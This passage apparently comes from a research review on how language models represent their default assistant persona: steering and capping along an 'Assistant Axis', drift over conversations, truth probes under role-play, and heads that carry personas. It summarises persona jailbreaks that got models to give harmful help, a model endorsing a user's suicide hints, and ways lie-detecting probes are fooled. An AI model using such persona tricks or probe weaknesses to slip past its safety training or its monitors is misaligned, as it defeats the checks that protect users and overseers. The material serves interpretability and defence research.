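Lu and colleagues collected 1,200 replies for each of the 275 roles. A judge model labeled each reply as fully playing the role, partly playing it while still identifying as an AI, or not playing it. They discarded the last group and averaged the full and partial replies separately, so one role could give both a "fully robot" and a "somewhat robot" vector. This produced 377 to 463 vectors per model.

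The leading component, the direction along which these vectors varied most, was nearly the same in all three models. Roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant were at one end, and ghost, bard and leviathan were at the other. The default assistant's average activation was 3% of the range away from one end of this component, but much closer to the middle on the next nine components.

Nothing guarantees that the leading component will concern the assistant in every model, so Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis directly as a difference of means:

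$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{default assistant}} - \bar{h}_{\text{fully played roles}}$$

At the middle layer, the axis had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the leading component in every model. The second average depends on which roles are on the list, so a list with fewer ghosts and oracles would give a somewhat different axis.

### Steering in each direction

Lu and colleagues steered models along the axis at a middle layer while the models played 50 roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer and debugger. Models usually accept these roles but still call themselves an AI. Qwen, playing an economist, told a user who asked where it came from that it was a language model developed in China. When steered away from the assistant, it claimed to come from São Paulo. All three models took on other identities more often when steered this way, and Llama and Gemma wrote mystical, theatrical prose under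 stronger steering. The economist's profession still came from the prompt, so moderate steering seems to change how fully a model plays a role more than which role it plays.

Steering models towards the assistant significantly reduced their harmful answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round safety training. The researchers tested 1,100 jailbreaks that assign the model a persona willing to help with harmful requests. Without steering, these produced harmful answers between 65% and 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for harmful questions without a persona. With steering, the model in most cases still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer.

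Steering along the axis also affects models without post-training. When Lu and colleagues gave two such models the opening "My job is to" and steered them towards the assistant, the models more often described supportive professions, such as therapist and consultant, and less often described a religious purpose. The default assistant therefore seems to build on helpful human characters that the model learned in pre-training.

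### Activation capping

Unlike ordinary steering, activation capping acts only when the projection onto the axis falls below a threshold $\tau$:

$$h' = h - v \cdot \min(v \cdot h - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here $v$ has length 1. Despite its name, the method keeps the projection from falling below $\tau$. Suppose $\tau$ is 10. If the projection is 7, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds $3v$ and raises the projection to 10. If the projection is 12, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes.

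Lu and colleagues had to cap several layers at once to get a useful effect. The best settings were layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. Harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic's summary gives the fall as roughly 50%. The researchers also replayed conversations that had gone badly. In one, Llama had endorsed a user's hints at suicide, but with capping its reply treated them as signs of serious distress.

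These benefits are probably a little overstated, because the researchers compared many combinations of layers and thresholds on the same tests and reported the best one. The threshold is close to the default assistant's average projection, so capping must change many ordinary assistant tokens as well as those where the model has drifted. None of the four benchmarks tests role-play, so it is unknown how much capping impairs a persona that a user legitimately wants, such as the nurse.

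### The assistant direction in other languages

Lu and colleagues worked only in English. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) extracted the axis from Qwen3-32B separately for 31 languages, using 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions. The cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. It was generally higher for languages with more text on the web, but Chinese was an exception, at only 0.62.

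Noise explains little of this. Two independent English extractions had a similarity of 0.969, and two Swahili ones 0.886. If the errors are independent, the similarity between the two underlying axes is about

$$\frac{0.378}{\sqrt{0.969 \times 0.886}} \approx 0.41$$

Translation could matter more, since a language model translated all the prompts and no native speaker checked them.

The differences in direction had only a small effect on behaviour. In nine languages, Yoo and colleagues combined a persona jailbreak with harmful requests and steered the model away from the assistant. Steering along the language's own axis raised the rate of harmful help by only 2.1 percentage points more than steering along the English axis. Here again, quite different vectors have similar effects, so a low cosine similarity doesn't show that the model has a separate assistant for each language.

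Capping thresholds transfer less well. The default assistant's average position was above the English threshold in English and below it in all 30 other languages, with the largest gaps in languages that have little text online. An English cap would therefore push the model away from its normal state in those languages, even when it hadn't drifted.

### Conversations that move a model along the axis

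To see when models leave the assistant end without a jailbreak, Lu and colleagues had other language models play the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The three models under study had no system prompt. They stayed near the assistant end when helping with coding and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. They moved most when the user pressed them to reflect on themselves, asked what their experience was like, requested a particular literary voice or disclosed emotional distress. Practical how-to questions, technical questions and requests for edits kept them where they were.

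Practical questions can also bring a model back. In one conversation, a jailbreak told Qwen to play an information broker who arranges insider trading. Qwen's position moved away from the assistant when the user asked about the broker's background, and towards the assistant when the user asked for explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research. After several explanations, Qwen was back in the assistant's usual range, even though the instruction to play the broker was still in the context. It had answered every earlier unethical question, but in half of the reruns it now refused to help obtain a fake passport.

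The latest user message predicted the model's position well, but it explained only 10% of the variation in how far the position had changed since the previous reply. This could be because each position depends only on the latest message, plus noise, which is a simpler explanation than positions carrying over from turn to turn. In that case, if successive messages were unrelated, the message would explain half as much of the variation in the change as in the position, or about 27% to 39%. Messages in one conversation are usually similar, which lowers the figure. If a message explains 65% of the variation in position, a correlation of about 0.55 between the positions predicted from successive messages would lower it to 10%.

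### Three explanations of drift

A model could drift from an assigned persona because, as Li and colleagues suggest, a longer conversation takes attention away from the system prompt. Suppose the persona words have a combined weight of 100 before the softmax divides by the total, and every other token has a weight of 1. With 100 other tokens in the context, the persona words get half of the attention. With 900, they get a tenth.

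Alternatively, the character signal might persist without overriding the assistant default. *Tracing the Persona Circuit*, presented at ICML 2026, supports this view. According to its lay summary, a model gathers clues about a character, combines them into a stable character intention, and then turns that intention into words. Drift often occurs when the character signal is present but too weak to overcome assistant-like behaviour. A small adjustment that strengthened the signal during generation made characters more consistent in long conversations and largely preserved reasoning ability. The summary names no models and gives no effect sizes, so it is hard to judge how strong the evidence is.

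Finally, the conversation might provide new evidence about who is speaking. A request for a spreadsheet formula, followed by a helpful answer, looks much more like a conversation with an AI assistant than one with an emergency nurse.

The log odds from the belief-updating account make the differences clearer. Let $L_t$ be the log odds of the assigned persona against the default assistant at turn $t$:

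$$L_t = b + s_t + e_t$$

The constant $b$ is the default character's initial advantage, $s_t$ is the persona instruction's contribution, and $e_t$ is the contribution of the conversation since then. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Situation | $b$ | $s_t$ | $e_t$ | Log odds | Probability of the persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First turn | −3 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 88% |
| Instruction has faded | −3 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 27% |
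| Conversation favours the assistant | −3 | 5 | −3 | −1 | 27% |
| Instruction has faded, default is weaker | −1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 73% |

A fading instruction and an assistant-like conversation can produce identical drift. A strong default can't cause drift on its own, because $b$ is the same at every turn. The default determines how small a change can make the model switch characters, and which character it returns to. The adjustment in *Tracing the Persona Circuit* would help in all these cases, because adding to $s_t$ raises the log odds regardless of what lowered them.

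### Signs of a strong default

Some internal evidence suggests that the assistant remains available while a model plays another character. Danilov and colleagues found four features in layer 9 of Gemma-3-4B that bring the assistant back. Amplifying them made the model comment on how it would play the character instead of playing it. Three of the four still worked after the persona had given a reply, but only if the steering covered at least part of the next user message. Unlike the role-play personas, characters in stories the model wrote shared very few features with the assistant. Role-play personas therefore seem to be partly built on the assistant, which would make it easier for the model to return to it. Because the steering was strong, the results show that these features can restore the assistant, but not that they cause ordinary drift.

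The strength of the default also seems to vary between models. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026), pairs of models debated 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. When a model debated a copy of itself, its replies settled into a style that differed from every other model's, even when neither copy had a side to defend. When two different models debated, each moved towards the other's style, but some moved more than others. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners' style, and GPT-4.1 nano readily adopted its partners' style. Ko and Geiping measured the text and not the activations, so it is difficult to separate a strong default from a strong response to the partner's words.

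### What behaviour says about each explanation

*CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured drift away from the assistant character in 57 real sessions between people and AI coding agents. The researchers copied each session at several points and asked the copy personal questions, such as which programming language it liked best. A judge model scored the answers from 0, for a plainly stated preference, to 3, for the usual disclaimer that an AI has none. The researchers compared each score with the model's score after meaningless filler text of the same length.

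In one representative session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real text than after the filler. Lu and colleagues had found that coding keeps models near the assistant end, but they measured activations while the model was helping with the task, whereas Ding and colleagues asked personal questions partway through. The size of the drop varied widely. Among the models Ding and colleagues added in September 2026, it was 1.20 points for Claude Opus 5 and almost zero for GPT-6. The average effect across all sessions is uncertain because five judge models disagreed even about its direction.

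The comparison with filler shows that length alone can't explain the drift. Text from an unrelated session had about the same effect as the real history, so the kind of text mattered more than what had happened in the session. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had already dropped by 0.68 points after one step, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped by the same amount between steps 5 and 25. Across the 57 sessions, the gap was present at the first measurement and then shrank slightly, whereas steady dilution of a signal would make it grow. An early shift followed by a plateau could occur if the text acts as evidence and each new piece has less effect than the last. However, these sessions had no assigned character, so there was no character instruction to fade.

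A single short reminder reversed most of the drift. In Claude Sonnet 5 it raised the average score from 1.54 to 2.91, and the score was still near the maximum about 100 messages later. Reminders in the same format about unrelated matters, such as unit conversions, raised it only to 1.90–2.16. A few recent sentences can therefore have more effect than a long session. But the reminder described the model as an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, which almost determines the answer to a question about its favourite language. The model may have followed the reminder without the rest of the assistant's character returning.

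Moving the activations back was less effective. When Ding and colleagues steered Qwen 3 32B along the Assistant Axis at layer 32, its projection onto the axis recovered, but its score fell by 0.24 points. Steering at one layer may not be enough, since Lu and colleagues had to cap activations at eight layers in the same model. Still, a model can return to the assistant's position on the axis without answering like the assistant.

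Fraile Navarro tested the agent Paul with the persona instruction missing entirely but the earlier conversation still in the context. After 1 to 15 automated status checks without the instruction, the agent failed in 37 of 40 sessions, for example by treating Paul as somebody else. It never failed in 20 sessions where the software sent the persona every time. Putting the instruction back restored Paul in all ten sessions that tested this. Information about a persona can therefore stay in the context without determining which character the model speaks as.

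Fifteen status checks caused no more failures than one, but this counts only weakly against a slow build-up of evidence, because a single check already caused a failure in all ten sessions and the rate could not rise further. The result also doesn't isolate the trained default, because the coding software's system prompt remained in place and could supply a rival identity. The conversation clearly mattered, since the Paul persona had persisted after the same removal when the earlier exchange was rich in his character. In the formula's terms, once $s_t$ was removed, the outcome depended on $e_t$. The study tested only Claude Opus 4.5.

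Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that in long dialogues, models drifted more from their assigned personas when users asked for practical help than when they interviewed the character. This is the best evidence that fading attention to the persona isn't the only cause of drift. The dilution of attention depends mainly on length, so it doesn't easily explain why the subject should matter. The difference could arise because practical requests give the model new evidence against the character, or because they call for an assistant-like answer whatever probability the model assigns to the character.

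### An intervention that separates the explanations

The clearest test would restore the instruction's contribution late in a conversation and leave everything else unchanged. Let $P$ be the positions in the system prompt, including any summary of the persona stored there. Each attention head's output splits into two sums:

$$\text{Attn}(i) = \Big(\sum_{j \in P} a_{ij} v_j + \sum_{j \notin P} a_{ij} v_j\Big) W_O$$

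At turn 50, a researcher would multiply the sum over $P$ by the factor that restores its size at turn 1. Increasing the heads' attention to the system prompt wouldn't work as well. Attention weights sum to one, so this would also reduce the conversation's contribution and change $s_t$ and $e_t$ together.

If the nurse persona drifted because its instruction lost influence, restoring the sum over $P$ should fully restore the persona. If the sum had hardly shrunk, or restoring it made little difference, the cause would lie in the conversation. The researcher could check this by replacing the cached keys and values of the later turns with those from an equally long conversation in which the nurse stays in character.

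Researchers need to measure the strength of the default separately at the first turn, before any persona has drifted. They could steer the model from each of several personas towards the assistant and record how much steering it takes to make the model drop the persona. If competition with the default matters, the personas that require the least steering should also drift first in ordinary conversation, even when their instructions fade at the same rate.

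## Whether a switch changes what the model represents as true

A persona can assert things that the default assistant would deny. A model playing a medieval physician may write that bleeding will strengthen a patient with a fever. The model might still represent this claim as false while writing it, or the switch might have changed what it represents as true.

To test whether a persona switch changes what a model represents as true, researchers look for a direction in activation space that separates true statements from false ones. They then check whether statements' positions along that direction change when the model's role changes. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with Gemma 3 27B in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* and found that some statements moved from the true side to the false side, or the reverse.

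### Fitting a factuality direction

The experiments used two kinds of yes/no questions. Generic questions covered basic science, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and the model's identity. Topic questions covered the subject of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences). In each set, "yes" was the factual answer about as often as "no".

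Lampinen and colleagues put each question to the model as a user message and wrote the reply themselves, once as "Yes" and once as "No". They recorded the residual stream at the answer token, so they had activations for both the factual and the non-factual answer to every question, regardless of which the model would have chosen. They then fit a logistic regression on 90% of the generic questions to find a direction separating the factual from the non-factual answers, and tested it on the other 10%.

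The first version of this direction was fitted only to questions without any earlier conversation. It cleanly separated right from wrong held-out answers, but an "opposite day" prompt reversed it. In this prompt, the user says that today is opposite day, and the model gives two wrong answers, such as that the Earth is larger than the Sun. Afterwards, wrong answers scored as more factual than right ones. A direction for ethics, fitted in the same way, also reversed.

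Lampinen and colleagues suspected that this direction represented the answer the model was expected to give, which is normally the true one because post-training rewards correct answers. They therefore added opposite-day copies of the generic questions to the training set, still labelled according to the real facts. The expected answer on opposite day is the false one, so a direction that represented only the expected answer could not fit both the original questions and the copies.

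They summarise the results with a margin score. If $\phi(q, a)$ is the regression's score for answer $a$ to question $q$, and $a_i^+$ and $a_i^-$ are the factual and non-factual answers to question $i$, then

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\right]$$

If the factual answer to a question scores 3 and the other answer scores −2, the question contributes 5 to the margin. If the scores later become −1 and 2, it contributes −3. A margin near 0 would mean that the direction no longer distinguishes the answers, and a negative margin would mean that it places the wrong answers closer to the factual end. The subtraction also cancels any shift that affects both answers equally, which matters because all answers moved somewhat towards the non-factual end in one of the conversations.

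### What flipped and what stayed the same

Lampinen and colleagues replayed two conversations as if Gemma had taken part in them. In one, from earlier research, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras, which some religious traditions regard as energy centres in the body, and eventually calls itself a god. The margin for generic questions stayed positive throughout both conversations, but the margin for topic questions became negative.

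The answers that the model chose for itself changed in a similar way. The table shows how often they were correct.

| Questions | No earlier conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The chakra result is clearer than the consciousness result because the right answers about a model's consciousness are open to dispute. The identity score fell after the chakra conversation, which suggests that the change also affected how the model represents facts about the speaker. This makes sense for a character who claims to be a god.

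The margin changed in much the same way when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation. In another script, Gemma voiced two models arguing about whether they were conscious. After a few turns, the margin rose and fell depending on which side Gemma was voicing. In the chakra conversation, adding an exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies moved the margin part of the way back towards the facts.

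Stories had much less effect than the conversations did. The margin hardly moved after Gemma had apparently written a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the Sun, and it moved somewhat more after a story about a conscious language model with Gemma's name.

The 12B version of Gemma 3 gave similar but weaker results, and the 4B version showed little reliable change, perhaps because it makes poorer use of long contexts. Qwen3 14B reproduced the opposite-day reversal, but it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly even without a conversation, so the researchers couldn't use it for the main experiments. The evidence that markings flip during a conversation therefore comes from one model family and a few conversations.

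### A steering vector that reverses its effect

Activations at the answer token can't have caused the answer, because it is already in the text when the model processes that token. For a steering experiment in Appendix B.8 of their paper, Lampinen and colleagues therefore fitted a separate direction, at the token before the answer, that predicts whether the factual answer is "yes".

Without an earlier conversation, steering along this direction made the model more likely to answer "yes" to the chakra questions. After the chakra conversation, the same steering made "no" more likely. For the consciousness questions, it shifted the answers the same way in both contexts.

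The reversal counts against any account in which directions keep a fixed meaning, including the shared-space account, and against the constant steering term in the belief-updating formula. A persona vector derived from short prompts may not have the same effect at turn 20 of a conversation.

However, a vector's effect can reverse even if its meaning doesn't. Suppose the vector always represents "the claim in this question is true". On opposite day, the model has to answer "no" when the claim is true. If the chakra conversation led later layers to do the same for chakra questions, the vector would push towards "no" while still representing the truth of the claim. The vector could also have a fixed meaning that depends on the speaker, such as "true according to the current character". A shared space is compatible with either possibility, but only if its supporters also specify how the role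 affects what a direction does.

Lampinen and colleagues point out that the steering doesn't test the representations they had probed, because those were at a different token position with a different function. They also can't rule out that asking a question changes the role the model is playing.

### What truth probes measure

Other experiments suggest that personas change the model's representation of truth very little. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B play 15 historical personas, including Darwin. They compared false statements the person would have believed, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light, with false statements on similar topics that the person would have rejected. A system prompt made Llama identify as the character every time, but both kinds of statement still scored close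 together on the false side of the truth probe. The falsehoods the person would have believed scored slightly higher for all 15 personas.

Sturgeon and colleagues also challenged the model after it asserted one of these beliefs. Even after fine-tuning on in-character answers, Llama defended the belief only 14% of the time, and it often retracted the claim without dropping the character. On the probe's scale, where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, fine-tuning on the persona raised the score of falsehoods the character believes by 0.05. The probe can register larger changes, since fine-tuning that produced emergent misalignment raised the score of falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28.

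Sturgeon and colleagues applied the probe to statements in the user's turn, where activations may carry little information about the model's own character, as the experiments with the Aura persona suggested. But the results hardly changed when they put the statements in the model's turn. The length of the conversation more likely explains why their results differed from those of Lampinen and colleagues, although the models and topics differed too.

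*Persona Perspectives* (2026) applied truth probes to eight models playing liberals and conservatives. Some probes gave significantly different probabilities to controversial statements depending on the persona, and all but one of these differences went in the expected direction. Personas may therefore shift what a model represents as true more easily when the truth is in dispute.

All these results depend on what a truth probe detects, and researchers disagree about that. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. For each question, they paired the character's false answer with the default assistant's true one. Many probes separated the two answers when each followed the prompt that produced it, but a probe could do that just by detecting which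 prompt was used. The researchers therefore also placed both answers after the character's prompt.

The table gives some results for Llama 3.3 70B. Each score is the probability that a probe ranks a true answer above a false one, so 0.5 is chance and 0 means the probe always ranks the false answer higher. In the last column, the false answer followed a formatting instruction and the true one did not.

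| Training examples for the probe | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the character's prompt | False answer obeys an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain true and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Plain statements and forced-opposite answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

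The first three probes seem to respond strongly to whether the answer complies with an instruction. von Klinski and colleagues designed the fourth to avoid this. Some of its training prompts instruct the model to always give the wrong answer, but the labels still follow the facts. Its perfect score on the instruction test is therefore unsurprising, but its result for the characters is impressive.

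This training closely resembles Lampinen and colleagues' use of opposite day, and the fourth probe also scored at least 0.900 on Gemma 3 27B, the model whose markings flipped. Both results could hold if Gemma has one direction that changes with the role and another that still represents the default assistant's view, or if a single prompt is too weak to flip a marking that a long conversation can. Von Klinski and colleagues tested only single exchanges, so applying their probe throughout the chakra conversation would be an obvious next step.

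Other studies show how easily a probe can measure something else:

- **The examples.** *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a probe trained on one unusual kind of lying scored only about 0.28 on other datasets. Training on every kind of example together gave a direction that worked on all of them.
- **The layer.** According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple affirmative statements were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4. Between layers 4 and 10, however, they ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards.
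- **The context.** Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, put a relevant sentence before a claim and measured the change in the probe's output. For probes trained without such sentences, an unrelated or scrambled sentence often changed the output about as much.
- **The wording.** Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, compared false and honest uses of the sentence "I do not know the answer." In Llama 3.3 70B, directions built from honest and deceptive personas separated them no better than random directions could. A direction built from what a model does and doesn't know separated them in two of four models, and narrowly in a third. Some trace of a model's knowledge can therefore survive a false denial.

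### Role-play, changed belief or expected answer

Lampinen and colleagues favour a role-play interpretation, in which the factuality direction follows the position of the character the model is currently playing. Alternatively, the conversation may change the model's stored belief about chakras, or the probe may detect only the answer expected at that point in the text.

A change of belief seems the least likely explanation. The model's weights stay fixed during a conversation, so the new belief would have to be in the cache. The margin also swung back and forth between speakers while the whole argument about consciousness stayed in the context, whereas a lasting change of belief should persist from one speaker to the next.

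The expected-answer reading is harder to dismiss. The expected answer also changes with the speaker in an argument, and it returns to normal when a user asks an ordinary question after a story. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) provides independent evidence that a probe can behave this way. Tran trained a probe to recognise correct first answers from Qwen2.5-7B, then left it unchanged while the user replied. The probe's score rose both when the model kept a wrong answer and when it switched to the right one, so it followed the answer the model settled on. This result didn't hold up on new questions in four other models.

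The opposite-day training is the best evidence against the expected-answer reading, but it covers only an instruction to reverse every answer. In the chakra conversation, the expected answers are wrong on one subject and normal on others, and the training set included no examples of this pattern.

The role-play reading explains both results. Someone playing opposite day still knows the Earth is smaller than the Sun, but a character who teaches people about chakras presumably believes they are real. A direction that represents what the character believes should therefore stay the same during opposite day and flip in the chakra conversation.

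*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) suggests why a model might learn such a direction. In its artificial training data, true statements tend to occur near other true ones. A model can then predict the next statement better by inferring early whether the source is truthful and carrying that information forward. A single estimate of truthfulness wouldn't explain Gemma's behaviour, though. The margin flipped for chakras but stayed positive for general science, so Gemma would need a separate estimate for each subject.

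### A patching result that would decide

Existing patching experiments mostly concern instructed lying. In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) told Llama-2-70b-chat to lie about simple scientific statements, and its accuracy fell to 4.4%. Copying the outputs of 46 attention heads from an honest run raised accuracy to 83%, and the reverse patch lowered accuracy in an honest run from 96.2% to 19.5%. But both runs judged the same statement, so the patch may have carried the answer "True" or "False" instead of anything about honesty.

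Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, reduced this problem by patching in average activations from many lying runs. In Llama-3.1-8B, the factuality directions for honest and lying runs were nearly parallel in early layers but rotated until they were nearly opposite in late ones. Patching the averages into a few middle-layer heads during honest runs reproduced most of the lying and most of the rotation, while patching random heads had almost no effect. They conclude that the lying and the rotation have a common cause, not that one produces the other.

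This suggests that a lying model first marks the facts correctly and then transforms the result. Gemma's layers don't show this sequence for the topic questions. The flip was already present in the earliest layers where the probe worked, about a third of the way through the model.

*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports the closest experiment on context, as opposed to an instruction to lie. The experiment copied one layer's activation from a neutral context into one sceptical of science. This restored the neutral behaviour in 50% of cases, but the result was not statistically significant.

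Two patches after the chakra conversation could separate the three readings. To replace the role in the first patch, researchers would find the heads that carry it, average their outputs over ordinary assistant conversations, and insert those averages while the model processes a chakra question. The ordinary conversations would cover unrelated subjects, so the averages would contain no answers about chakras. If the chakra conversation had changed a stored belief, the marking should stay flipped even when the assistant's manner returned.

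The second patch would change only the marking. Suppose the model has just answered "Yes" when asked whether a blocked chakra can cause a sore throat. At that token, researchers would replace the value along the factuality direction with the value from a run without the conversation. The model would then choose a treatment from a lettered list. If the marking represents what the character takes to be true, the patch should make the model less likely to choose a treatment for chakras. If it only records that "Yes" was the expected answer, the choice should stay the same.

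| Reading | Marking of chakra claims after replacing the role | Choice of treatment after changing the marking |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | Returns to normal | Changes |
| Changed belief | Stays flipped | Changes |
| Expected answer | Returns to normal | Stays the same |

The second patch would act on the representations that Lampinen and colleagues probed, at the same position. Schouten and colleagues have done something similar in Llama2-13b. When they moved a premise's representation towards the false end of a truth direction, the probability of a conclusion that followed from the premise fell by up to about 10 percentage points. But they measured that probability using the same direction, not the model's choices.

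An unchanged choice would be harder to interpret than a changed one, because the model could still read the claim from earlier replies in the cache. Researchers would need to change the marking in those replies too before concluding that the marking had no effect on decisions.

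## Whether interventions change the character or only its style

If an intervention changes which treatment a model chooses, it has changed more than the model's style. Most persona experiments use a less demanding measure, either counting words typical of the character or asking a judge model to rate how strongly a reply shows a trait. If an intervention only made the default assistant blunt and brief, its replies might score well on either measure of an emergency nurse persona, even if the advice was still the assistant's. High scores on these measures are therefore not evidence against the style-imitation account.

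### Three attention heads and six traits

In *Steering at the Source*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) looked for the components that produce persona vectors in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They studied six traits: evil, sycophancy, hallucination (making up facts), humour, passion, and a "loser" persona that expects to fail.

Izawa and colleagues first computed a persona vector at every layer and compared the layers by cosine similarity. In the residual stream, the vector's direction changed gradually at first, turned sharply after one attention layer (layer 20 in Qwen, layer 14 in Llama), and then stayed nearly constant to the end. Average activations for ordinary text showed no such turn in Llama and only a weak one in Qwen, so the turn seems specific to personas. They then steered the output of one attention or MLP layer at a time.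 Trait scores rose substantially only at the attention layers where the direction had turned, except that hallucination scores in Qwen rose most at layer 19.

The next step was to divide the chosen layer's persona vector among its heads. If $p_i$ is the part that head $i$ adds and $p$ is the vector for the whole attention output, the head's contribution score is

$$s_i = p_i \cdot p, \qquad \sum_i s_i = p \cdot p = \lVert p \rVert^2$$

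The scores add up to the squared length of $p$ because the heads' parts add up to $p$. Heads 3, 5 and 28 stood out in Qwen, and heads 24, 30 and 32 in Llama. Izawa and colleagues call them Style Modulation Heads. The Llama numbers need checking before anyone repeats the experiment, because the paper also lists a head 0 in that layer, and the layer's 32 heads would then be numbered 0 to 31. The Llama heads worked for all six traits and the Qwen heads for five. For the sixth, hallucination, three heads in layer 19 of Qwen worked best.

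Steering any of these heads raised trait scores. Izawa and colleagues also gave Qwen prompts that asked for a trait, then set the high-scoring heads in layers 20, 15 and 19 to zero, one after another. Trait scores fell sharply, while zeroing random heads caused no such drop. The high-scoring heads therefore also matter for prompted traits, although this test covered more heads than the original three.

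Strong steering of the residual stream often makes the text incoherent, so Izawa and colleagues also compared steering at different places in the model. For each place, they calculated the average trait score it could reach while a judge still rated the replies at least 80 out of 100 for coherence. The table gives the results for making Qwen humorous.

| Where the vector was added | Average humour score |
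|---|---|
| Residual stream after the MLP | 17.8 |
| Residual stream after attention | 29.6 |
| Whole attention output | 28.9 |
| The three heads | 60.7 |
| The three heads and two that push the opposite way | 41.1 |

Across all traits, whether added or suppressed, the three heads came first in 11 of 12 comparisons in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama. The Llama exceptions were attempts to increase evil, sycophancy and hallucination. In two larger models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, the effective heads were spread over several layers, so the number three is not a general rule.

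### Whether the heads carry the persona or only its style

Izawa and colleagues write that the heads have "minimal impact on factual content or instruction following", and the conference's lay summary of *Steering at the Source* describes AI systems that can "adapt their tone" without losing their ability to reason. The evidence about factual content comes mostly from MMLU, the multiple-choice exam benchmark, and is weak for steering. MMLU accuracy changed by no more than 0.5% for five of the six traits even when residual-stream steering had reduced the replies to nonsense, so it probably wouldn't reveal subtler damage either. Accuracy may have changed so little because the steering applied only to response tokens. If the model answered with a single letter, it would have computed that letter at the last prompt token, before the steering began.

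Zeroing the heads is a better test because it also covered the prompt, and MMLU accuracy still stayed stable. However, an evil assistant and a kind one can know the same facts, so a stable score doesn't show that the rest of the character was unaffected. Hallucination is the only trait that directly concerns facts, and it was also the only one for which MMLU scores weren't stable and different heads were chosen in Qwen. We would expect this if the usual three heads carried manner and other components carried content. But in Llama, the same three heads worked for hallucination too.

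The trait scores also measure more than tone. The judge is instructed to check whether a reply is intended to cause harm when scoring evil, and whether it discourages action when scoring the loser persona. A cheerful reply that recommended poisoning a neighbour should therefore count as evil. If the judge followed its instructions, the heads affect what the model advises as well as how it phrases the advice. Izawa and colleagues also conclude that harmful responses are "not just stylistic artifacts", because increasing the harmful traits through these heads sometimes lowered MMLU and instruction-following scores more than residual-stream steering did.

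The evidence therefore does not fully support the name "Style Modulation Heads." The persona might be mostly style, or these heads might carry its style while its decisions depend on something else. A researcher could test this by zeroing the heads in a model that triages patients differently when prompted as a nurse. If the assistant's tone returned but the nurse's triage decisions remained, the heads would carry only style, and the persona would include more than style. If the decisions also reverted, the heads would carry more than style.

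Layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B also falls within layers 9 to 20, the range where Sun and colleagues had to replace the cache to bring out Priya, the anxious programmer. The two studies therefore found roughly the same location, but it may be only where the model handles a character's manner.

### When broken text scores as in character

Sun and colleagues counted 19 words and phrases as markers of Priya. Some, such as "bootcamp" and "three months", came from her system prompt, and others, such as "um", "uh" and "oh no", were signs of hesitation. With its whole cache replaced, the model wrote repetitive text that contained these markers at a higher rate than ordinary Priya replies did, so the damaged text scored as more like Priya than those replies.

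Stricter word matching hardly changed the results. It lowered the count for the middle layers from 15.5 to 14.3 per 100 words, because "sorry" no longer counted twice inside "I'm so sorry". It still couldn't distinguish a nervous speaker from a malfunctioning model. The nurse's word list also included "starter", "yeast" and "flour", and the user had asked about a sourdough starter, so any reply that stayed on the subject would seem nurse-like.

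Judge models can make the same mistake. In one example, Izawa and colleagues told Qwen to be humorous and then steered it further in that direction. At a steering strength of 1.5, its reply scored 86.9 for humour and 10.7 for coherence. At 2.5, the reply was largely the word "like" but still scored 55.9 for humour. Three human raters agreed with the judge on 92.8% of trait comparisons, but they compared only pairs of coherent replies with very different scores. Izawa and colleagues also report coherence separately, which makes the problem visible.

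Sun and colleagues tried to remove the confound with a preregistered experiment. The new target persona wrote fluently and differed from the nurse in the structure of its replies. Before asking anyone to label the texts, they checked whether simple features could separate the personas, and found that length could. They then built a decoy that matched the target's wordiness, but in doing so they introduced list markers that made the decoy easy to identify. They stopped before collecting any labels, which seems right because annotators could have identified the persona by looking for a list. They attribute the failure to the texts and note that it doesn't show that persona behaviour is impossible to measure.

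### Measurements that do not depend on style

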